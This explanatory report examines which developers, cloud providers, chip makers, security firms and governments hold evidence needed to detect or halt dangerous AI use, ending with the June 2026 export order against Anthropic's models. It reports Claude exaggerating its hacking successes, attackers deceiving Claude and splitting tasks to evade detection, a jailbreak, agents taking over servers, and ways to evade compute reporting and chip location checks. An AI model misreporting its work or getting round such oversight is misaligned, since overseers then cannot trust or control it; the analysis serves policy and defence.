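A developer's own settings sometimes create gaps in its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that stopped the filters from blocking contractors' conversations and from recording what they flagged, so no reviewer received a warning. Anthropic could reconstruct the missing alerts only because it had kept the raw conversations. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent in the affected period, and Sonnet marked 1,197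 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.

Some business customers have no-retention contracts, which require the developer to delete prompts and answers once it has processed them. A classifier may still screen the text as it passes through, but nobody can search it later with a better classifier or a new question. Anthropic found all of its cases between July and October by searching saved text. If it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January break-in or the May visa application. If the same thing happened in a no-retention customer's account, the developer would have only account and billing records, and perhaps an alert.

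Customers have good reasons for such contracts, since a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model at all if another company stores its confidential text. A developer could keep only the records of flagged activity, but it would then have no record of behavior that its classifiers could not yet detect.

When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, the developer may hold only part of the evidence. The cloud provider usually holds the account and payment details and, depending on the contract, may also prevent the developer from seeing the prompts and answers. The developer might then know how its model tends to misbehave without knowing that a particular customer's copy is doing so. It may also fail to recognise a user it has banned from its own service if they return through a reseller.

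The biggest gap in developers' records comes from openly released weights. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the July attack, the model's developer did not need to receive any of the commands or answers, and the same is true when an attacker runs an open model. The developer will have training logs and capability tests from before the release, which may show that the model could be dangerous. After release, it has no customer account to close and no running copy to stop. Evidence of misuse has to come from the owner of the computers or from the victim.

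## Customer checks and chip location: what cloud providers and chip makers can see

Cloud providers own many of the computers that run AI models, so they may have live evidence about a model that its developer can no longer monitor. A provider can cut off a customer, but it usually does not know what the customer is computing. Chip makers have a less direct view of how the computers are used and can lose track of their chips after delivery.

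The US government has tried to use both customer checks and chip location. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has begun to demand location checks from some of its buyers.

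### Rules on who can rent computing power

The 2024 proposal had two parts. The first followed a 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. US providers would have had to run a customer identification program, similar to the checks a bank makes when someone opens an account. They would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and verified the customer's identity. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to do the same.

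The second part came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A provider would have had fifteen days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The order provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications).

Neither part appears to have become binding. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which is from his first term, but Commerce does not seem to have finished the identity rules.

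Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report an American developer's training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommended extending the record-keeping to domestic customers that use frontier-scale computing power.

A different rule has applied since November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Shipments to qualifying US-owned buyers there are exempt, but the exporter has to report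 them, which gives the government some record of where those chips went.

BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, announced the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). For that purpose, a data center has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, as it would have under the 2024 proposal, but not what the customer is training. A French-owned company could train a very dangerous model in a French data center without triggering the control on remote access, while a Chinese-owned company would trigger it with a large but harmless project.

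The two measures also differ in timing. A license decision comes before the service starts and depends on facts that rarely change, such as ownership. The 2024 training reports would have covered a particular training run, so they would have been closer to a signal for a pause, but fifteen days is slow for that purpose.

### What a provider sees by default

Heim and colleagues described four roles that a cloud provider could play in AI regulation. A securer protects customers' models and data from theft. A record keeper stores information about who used which machines, so that investigators can trace an incident. A verifier checks a customer's identity and claims, for example by comparing a declared purpose with the load on the machines. An enforcer limits or withdraws computing power. Governments already give banks and airlines similar duties.

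To judge whether providers could do all this, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarises what they found about the records.

| Record | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes, much of it | Who claims to be renting |
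| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Hardly ever | The largest computation the customer could have run |
| Groups of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Partly, probably by making the work less efficient | Whether the work resembles AI training |
| Single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Partly, probably at the same cost | The same, in more detail |
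| Content | Code, training data, model settings | Providers do not normally collect it | Purpose |

Providers already collect the first three kinds of record because they need them to bill customers and maintain their machines. Only some collect the fourth. Providers generally design their services so that staff cannot read a customer's code and data, since few businesses would rent machines otherwise.

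The records are therefore most reliable on how much computing a customer used and least reliable on what it was for. A customer may get past an identity check with a false name, but cannot use 10,000 chips while paying for ten. A provider can use the bill alone to calculate an upper limit on the operations a customer has run, even without knowing what the work was, a method that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting.

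Guessing the type of work is harder. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. They cite a classifier, trained on records from more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers ran most such test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider that classified 2,000 jobs a month would get 100 wrong and might report some innocent customers to a regulator.

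A provider could reduce these errors by asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declarations with the measurements, and having staff investigate any mismatch. This would take longer than an automatic alarm. It would probably also need the customer's cooperation, and a company with something to hide would cooperate no more than it had to.

Some of the 2024 analysis is dated. Frontier developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with agents that run code and use tools, so low internet traffic is a less reliable sign of training. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test of a trained model's abilities, which a rule about large training runs would not have targeted.

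Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible to cut off an account, which providers do routinely. They judged it impossible to cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because the provider cannot tell which of the customer's jobs is running it. A provider warned about a rogue model would have to suspend the whole account or ask the customer to find the right job. If an agent had hijacked a hospital's server, suspending the hospital's account would stop the hospital's own work as well as the agent.

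### A large training run in numbers

The 10^26 threshold shows how visible a big training run is. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on paper. Suppose that training achieves 40 percent of this, or 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips

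A customer who wants to finish in three months therefore needs about 32,000 chips running day and night. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $139 million. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 22 megawatts, excluding cooling. The provider's sales staff would know about an order this large weeks or months before the first calculation, which makes it one of the few pause signals that can arrive before the activity starts.

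The fifteen-day deadline in the 2024 proposal would have wasted some of that advantage. If the provider reported fifteen days after the start, the customer would already have completed a sixth of the run. The provider could report much earlier, since it needs only the order to make the calculation.

But none of these figures measures danger. A customer training a harmless translation model could rent the same chips for the same 90 days as one training a model to attack power grids. A cloud provider also could not tell which of Executive Order 14110's thresholds for developer reports applied to a customer's model, because it does not see the training data. The threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, which takes only about 32 chips for 90 days.

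A determined customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing the work equally among three providers, each of which would see fewer than 11,000 chips and about 3.3×10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring" in banking, where criminals split a large transfer into amounts too small for the bank to report. They recommend standard reports that a regulator can add up across providers. Dividing a training run is harder than dividing a bank transfer because the chips need fast connections to each other, but the three parts could be dangerous even if they belonged to different models.

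Hardware improvements weaken any rule based on the number of chips. A training run that needs about 32,000 chips would need only about 8,000 if each chip were four times as fast. A threshold based on the number of computing operations avoids this problem, but it can still become outdated if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

At the other end of the scale, an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control might rent eight chips and run a stolen or openly released model on them. At the same useful speed, those chips would take about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations. To the provider, the agent would look like any other small paying customer. An agent that sends its questions to a model hosted elsewhere needs no AI chips of its own, only an ordinary server, like the customer application on Modal that OpenAI's agents took over in July.

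Cloud providers could still help stop such an agent if somebody else supplied the missing detail. For example, a victim might have the network address an attack came from. The provider that owns the address can close the account that was using it, subject to its legal duties of secrecy to customers. Its billing records are enough to identify the account.

### Confidential computing and private data centers

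Confidential computing keeps a cloud provider from reading what its customer is processing, even though the provider owns the machine. Normally, a computer decrypts data before working on it, and anyone who controls the machine could in principle copy it then. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the machine's other software cannot read. The processor also signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that its maker built in. The customer checks this statement before sending any secrets.

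Providers lose little in everyday monitoring, because they do not normally read customers' code and data. They can still see the bill, number of chips, power use and volume of traffic. They may lose some detailed readings from individual machines, because these can reveal too much about the work. They lose more after an incident. A provider with a court order could once copy the contents of a suspect machine while it was running, but now it may recover only encrypted data.

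Confidential computing does not make the machine harder to stop. The provider can pull the plug on a computation it cannot read.

The same technology could eventually give outsiders more information. The processor can sign a statement about the software it is running, so a developer could, for example, prove to a provider or regulator that it had run a required safety test without showing anyone the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this use promising but still in need of development. It also depends on the customer's willingness to provide proof, and an attacker would use the encryption but decline to do so.

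Heim and colleagues noted that some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with one of the big cloud companies. When the developer and the provider are the same company, it has every record in the table above, including the content, and can halt a job without asking anyone, which makes this the best arrangement for a fast internal pause.

An independent cloud provider keeps its own records, which a regulator can compare with the developer's account. If the developer uses a private data center, a regulator who doubts that account has less to check it against. Outsiders such as the electricity supplier or chip maker may have records, but these show little beyond the size of the site. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted any duties on cloud providers to cover internal use as well, so that a company could not escape them by saying it had no customers.

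### What a chip maker sees after a sale

A chip maker's order book shows the buyer, the type of chip, the quantity and the delivery address. The buyer is often a server manufacturer, which builds the chips into computers and sells them, sometimes through dealers. Each seller knows who bought from it, but the chip maker may not.

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that US prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*,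 listed the scale of the diversion among the questions still open after the hearing. If authorities ordered a pause of all large AI computers now, nobody could give them a complete list of where those computers are.

After delivery, a chip maker can learn more only if the owner runs software that reports back. Nvidia's program for this, Fleet Intelligence, combines server telemetry with measurements of communication delay to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, the type of processor used for most AI work. That is enough for about three of the training runs calculated above, but only a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

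Nvidia has been making the software harder to refuse. It first made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has not given a start date for this requirement.

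The requirement leaves out cloud companies in the US and foreign companies that use their chips themselves. It will also work best on honest owners, because a smuggler has no reason to install the software and can disconnect the machines from the internet if it is already there. Nvidia might then notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but the owner could also have switched the machines off for repair, so somebody would have to visit the site to find out.

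### How a delay becomes a distance

The location check relies on the speed of light. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster through the cable. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Half of that time is the most the signal can have spent travelling one way, so:

Maximum distance = (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 km

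If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, where the timing server is located. Shenzhen, China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A 30-millisecond reply is inconclusive, because a crowded network in Singapore could cause the same delay. The operator can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, or add servers in other cities and see where the circles of possible locations overlap.

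The operator also needs to know that the right chip sent the reply. Otherwise, a smuggler could move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for it. To prevent this, the chip can sign each reply with a secret key. But anyone who extracts that key can defeat the check by using it to sign replies from another computer.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, pointed to demonstrations of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the method has been tried in practice. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. To confirm that a chip is within that distance, the server has to receive the reply within about a third of a millisecond. Every extra tenth of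 a millisecond of delay in the equipment adds 10 km to the measured distance.

Locating a chip to within 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, which can contain dozens of data centers. Someone enforcing a pause would also need the owner's name or a street address, which would have to come from sales records or an inspection.

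A location reading can reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but, like a cloud provider's bill, it can't show whether the chip is training a dangerous model or sitting idle. It would also miss a misbehaving agent running on a chip that is where it should be.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some of these checks for exported chips. The original bill would have made chip makers include location-verification technology, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses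 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also quotes a report of his support. Congress passes the defense bill every year, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of December 5.

The committee's version lists several acceptable mechanisms and leaves the choice to Commerce, so it would not necessarily require live location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes two of these mechanisms: a periodic audit at the place where the chips should be, and a ping, which is an automatic message to which the chip replies. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds written assurances from the companies involved as a third possibility.

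The choice between pings and audits would greatly affect how useful the data is for a pause. A chip maker using pings could learn within minutes that a chip had moved or stopped answering, while one relying on audits wouldn't find out until the next visit. Rehman also objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and advance notice would give a dishonest owner time to rearrange the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but little is needed to see that an audit is easier to fool when the owner expects it.

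Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, if the final law keeps the committee's deadline. The committee's text requires only what is feasible and practicable at the time of enactment. Chips already abroad may be harder to cover than new ones, because their current owners would have to install any mechanism that relies on software.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia announced its own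 location requirement less than three weeks later, which makes his account more believable. Approximate location checks are clearly possible, at least for customers who cooperate.

### Whether a chip maker can switch off a sold chip

Chip makers cannot currently switch off AI chips remotely after selling them. When commentators and policymakers suggested in 2025 that exported chips should have a remote off switch, Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Barnett and colleagues found that no working prototype of such a switch existed. Fleet Intelligence and the checks in the Chip Security Act would not provide one, because they concern a chip's location. If Nvidia found a chip in the wrong country, it would have to ask the owner or a government to act.

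Nvidia's main objection is that hackers could find and use the switch. The company also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid chips that an American company or the US government could disable. But the security risk is real, because one secret command that worked on every chip would be a very attractive target. An attacker who obtained it could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories.

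The case for an off switch is strongest when no owner will cooperate, as with smuggled chips. The authorities may at best learn from a location check that the chips are in a country where they have no power to seize them. A safer design might require each chip to renew a license regularly and stop working if the license ran out. But owners would then depend on the chip maker's servers to keep their chips running, and a fault in those servers could halt thousands of computers at once.

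For now, a chip maker can refuse new orders, withdraw partner status and end support. These measures can hurt a customer over several months, but chips already installed keep running. Only the people who control the site, or a government that can compel them, can cut the power within minutes.

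## PromptLock and the 2025 espionage campaign: what security firms can and cannot tell

Security firms collect evidence from the machines that attackers break into, so they can notice harm that a developer, cloud provider or chip maker would miss. But they can seldom tell whether the attackers used an AI model, or which one.

In August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found AI-powered ransomware, a program that locks or steals a victim's files and demands money. ESET had the program but did not know that researchers at New York University had written it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic knew which accounts the group had used, but its report included almost nothing that other organisations could search for in their own records.

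### What security firms record

Security firms draw on four main sources.

| Source | What it records | How soon | What it can show about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on customers' machines | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | Seconds | A model running on the machine, or a program that contacts one |
| Network sensors | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | Seconds to minutes | Contact with a known AI service, though encryption usually hides the content |
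| Malware collections | Suspicious files that people upload | Whenever somebody uploads one | Instructions to a model inside the file, or code that looks AI-written |
| Hired investigations | Detailed logs and copies of disks from one victim | Often days or weeks after the break-in | The same signs in more depth, but not the attacker's conversations with a model |

Of these, only the software on customers' machines can also stop an attack directly, by blocking a program or cutting the machine off from the network.

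An AI agent's commands usually reach a victim the same way a human's do. The model runs on its developer's servers and sends instructions to the attacker's computer, which connects to the victim. The victim's sensors record only that connection. In the espionage campaign, Claude worked mostly with common open-source hacking tools, so the victims' logs would mainly have shown those tools. A very fast attack might raise suspicion, but ordinary scanning programs are fast too.

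### A file without an author

ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found the ransomware during his daily review of uploads to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus products. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that Md Raz, the file's lead author, said it had evaded all the major products. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it in a press release on August 27.

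ESET (2025) could tell which model PromptLock used because the model's name was in the code. It was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with openly released weights. On each run, the program sent the model the same built-in written instructions, and the model returned new malicious code. Knowing the model did not help ESET find the program's author, because anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and run it without an OpenAI account. ESET knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded the file.

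The NYU team had avoided commercial models partly because, as Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explained in *Ransomware 3.0*, cloud providers block requests for ransomware and may revoke the customer's access. They also wanted to show that an attacker could manage without one of these providers. If they had used a commercial model, its provider would probably have had an alert and an account name, and could have asked the university for an explanation.

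ESET learned PromptLock's origin because the authors got in touch, which a criminal author would not have done. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the contact to two days after the announcement, while ESET dates the update on its page to September 3, a week after the press release. Both dates could be right if ESET took several days to publish the correction.

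Accounts of the mix-up differ on how wrong ESET was. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET mistook the files for working criminal ransomware after the NYU team uploaded them without clearly marking their academic origin. But ESET's press release had already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET had not seen it used in a real attack. ESET was right about the program's stage of development but did not know who had written it. News coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* told readers that hackers had found a practical use for local AI models.

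A university experiment would therefore have triggered a rule that ordered a pause at the first sign of AI-powered ransomware. The pause would also have stopped little, because people already had their own copies of gpt-oss-20b.

ESET's evidence was useful for defence even without identifying the malware's author. The company published seven file fingerprints, short strings calculated from a file's contents, which any organisation could look for on its own machines. The NYU researchers doubted that traditional defences would work for long, because the model writes different code each time. Responding to a similar concern, ESET said that the program requesting the code stays the same, so security software can recognise it.

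ESET was right about the files it had, but attackers can change the requesting program too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A fingerprint of the old version would not match the new one.

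### Accounts without public evidence

Anthropic detected the Chinese group's activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and contacted the authorities. It disclosed the campaign on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Some coverage wrongly described all 30 as breached.

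The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the major steps.

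Anthropic could see the group's activity against all its targets, while each victim could see at most the activity on its own network. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of the clues to the group's identity in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein also cited similarities to the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. He said he could not disclose all the evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution.

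Anthropic's account records also covered only the group's use of Claude, so they would have missed any work done with other models. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. A pause trigger based on the number of break-ins a model reported would therefore have counted some that never happened.

Anthropic at first wrote in its public summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An outsider without access to the logs could not have established the right figure.

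### The dispute over indicators

Security researchers objected that the report contained no threat indicators, the traces of an attack that others can search for in their own records. These include network addresses and file fingerprints like the ones ESET had published for PromptLock. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told his LinkedIn followers that there was "nothing in the report" they could act on. He added that the attackers' methods were off-the-shelf and existing tools could already detect them.

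An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn made a similar complaint on November 16, as the technology news site The Stack reported. Djnn wanted to know which tools the attackers had used, who was at risk and how defenders could recognise an AI agent in their networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without such details, other organisations could not check whether they too had been victims.

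Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked for different details, such as examples of prompts, code and failures. She said it remained unclear which tasks AI had accelerated. Only the transcripts, not network addresses, could show how much the operators relied on Claude.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to give them to the general public. This answers part of the complaint, since a large technology firm with an agreement could search its records. A chemical manufacturer without one depended on Anthropic to spot it among the targets and notify it. Beaumont's point about existing detections also weakens his case for new indicators. If the victims'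 security software could already detect the tools, the victims needed Anthropic's list less, although they still would not have known that Claude was running the tools.

SC Media questioned the gap of about two months between detection and publication, but acknowledged that Anthropic might have needed the time to help victims, work with law enforcement or contain the threat. Anthropic could stop Claude's part in the campaign by banning the accounts, without publishing anything. The delay mattered more to organisations outside the private sharing groups, and to any smaller AI developer whose model the same operators might have tried next.

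Anthropic has since become more open with such evidence. In its September 2026 report, it lists indicators for the Russian group and names the group's malware. It also notes that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, which used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic was able to add how the group had used Claude.

### Matching an attack to an account

Investigators without access to account records have to infer the use of AI from an attacker's habits. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a China-aligned group was using language models for its phishing emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* lists signs including invented institutions and single messages that mixed English, Mandarin and German. Volexity acknowledged that no single sign could prove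 the use of a model, and based its conclusion on the combination.

OpenAI had more direct evidence about activity that overlapped with this group's. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. Some of the code the users worked on also resembled malware Volexity had described. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with other companies. An email address was enough to connect the two sets of evidence, so a security firm may not need to send a developer a victim's full logs. But OpenAI also saw the users looking into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and could not find out whether they did.

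Google has both kinds of evidence, since it develops the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get around a login check. Google had high confidence that an AI had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe that the AI was Gemini, but it named no other model. Google warned the maker of the vulnerable software and may have prevented a mass attack without knowing which model had helped, but a pause would have required identifying it.

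The same report shows how much easier this is when malware contacts a commercial model. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that ESET found first, sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Its code specifies the Gemini model, and it needs an access key to use Google's service. Google could therefore look for the activity on its own systems as well as on infected phones, and it disabled the operation's assets. But the operators can replace the key remotely, so closing one account might stop the program only briefly.

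Account records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such an account is in the theft victim's name, although the developer can still cancel the key. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said AI was making attacks cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. A reseller's account may combine many users' requests, and an attacker with an open model needs no account. As more attackers work this way, developers will be able to identify the culprit less often.

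### Acting on millions of machines at once

A security firm that cannot identify the AI model behind a malicious program can still act against the program on all its customers' machines. The US security firm CrowdStrike showed how quickly an update can reach those machines on July 19, 2024, when it sent a faulty one to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks in many countries lost access to their systems. Staff had to repair many machines by hand because the machines could not start up properly to receive the corrected version. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion.

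The same channel could carry an order to block a dangerous AI agent within minutes. But a rule that blocked every program containing instructions to a model would also disable legitimate software, and Raz and colleagues expect malicious and legitimate programs of this kind to become harder to tell apart. CrowdStrike responded to the outage by promising to release such updates in stages, so that faults would show up on a few machines first. An emergency block released in stages would reach the remaining machines later, giving the agent more time to spread.

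## What governments hold: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the reporting rules that followed

Governments, unlike security firms, can order a developer to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

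The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June 2026 order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order is the closest any government has come to imposing a pause on a frontier developer. The government acted on a problem that Amazon had found and reported by phone.

### From a phone call to an order

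Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

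*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The warning did not pass through a formal reporting system in either version.

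| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and share | Amazon found the jailbreak and told the government on June 11 | 2 days from the release |
| Attribute | Amazon knew which model it was testing | None |
| Decide | Officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), called Anthropic and sent the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 | About a day |
| Halt | Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. | Under 5 hours |

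The whole sequence took less time than Hugging Face and OpenAI needed in July just to establish whose agents were responsible for the break-in. The evidence came from a test of a named product, so nobody had to trace an attack to a model.

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then asked to speak with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told POLITICO that the request came around noon and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls, officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information and did not agree to do so.

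The two sides disagree about how much choice Anthropic had. A senior White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. The person close to Anthropic said nobody had asked for cooperation and the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. If the 90 minutes began with the letter, they ended at 6:51 p.m. Herrera and Nolan place the ultimatum before the letter, so some of the 90 minutes may have passed during the calls.

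### The legal tool

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department normally has to publish a new restriction and invite comments before imposing it, but an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, as Lawfare explained. Commerce does not have to publish the letter either. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

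The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a license before its own foreign employees could use the models.

Whether using a chatbot counts as an export is less clear. A customer abroad who sends a prompt receives text, while the model stays on the developer's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the question unsettled, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretches laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order also raises a constitutional doubt, because earlier courts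 had treated published computer code as protected speech. Lawfare, however, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The question remained open after Anthropic complied and Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later.

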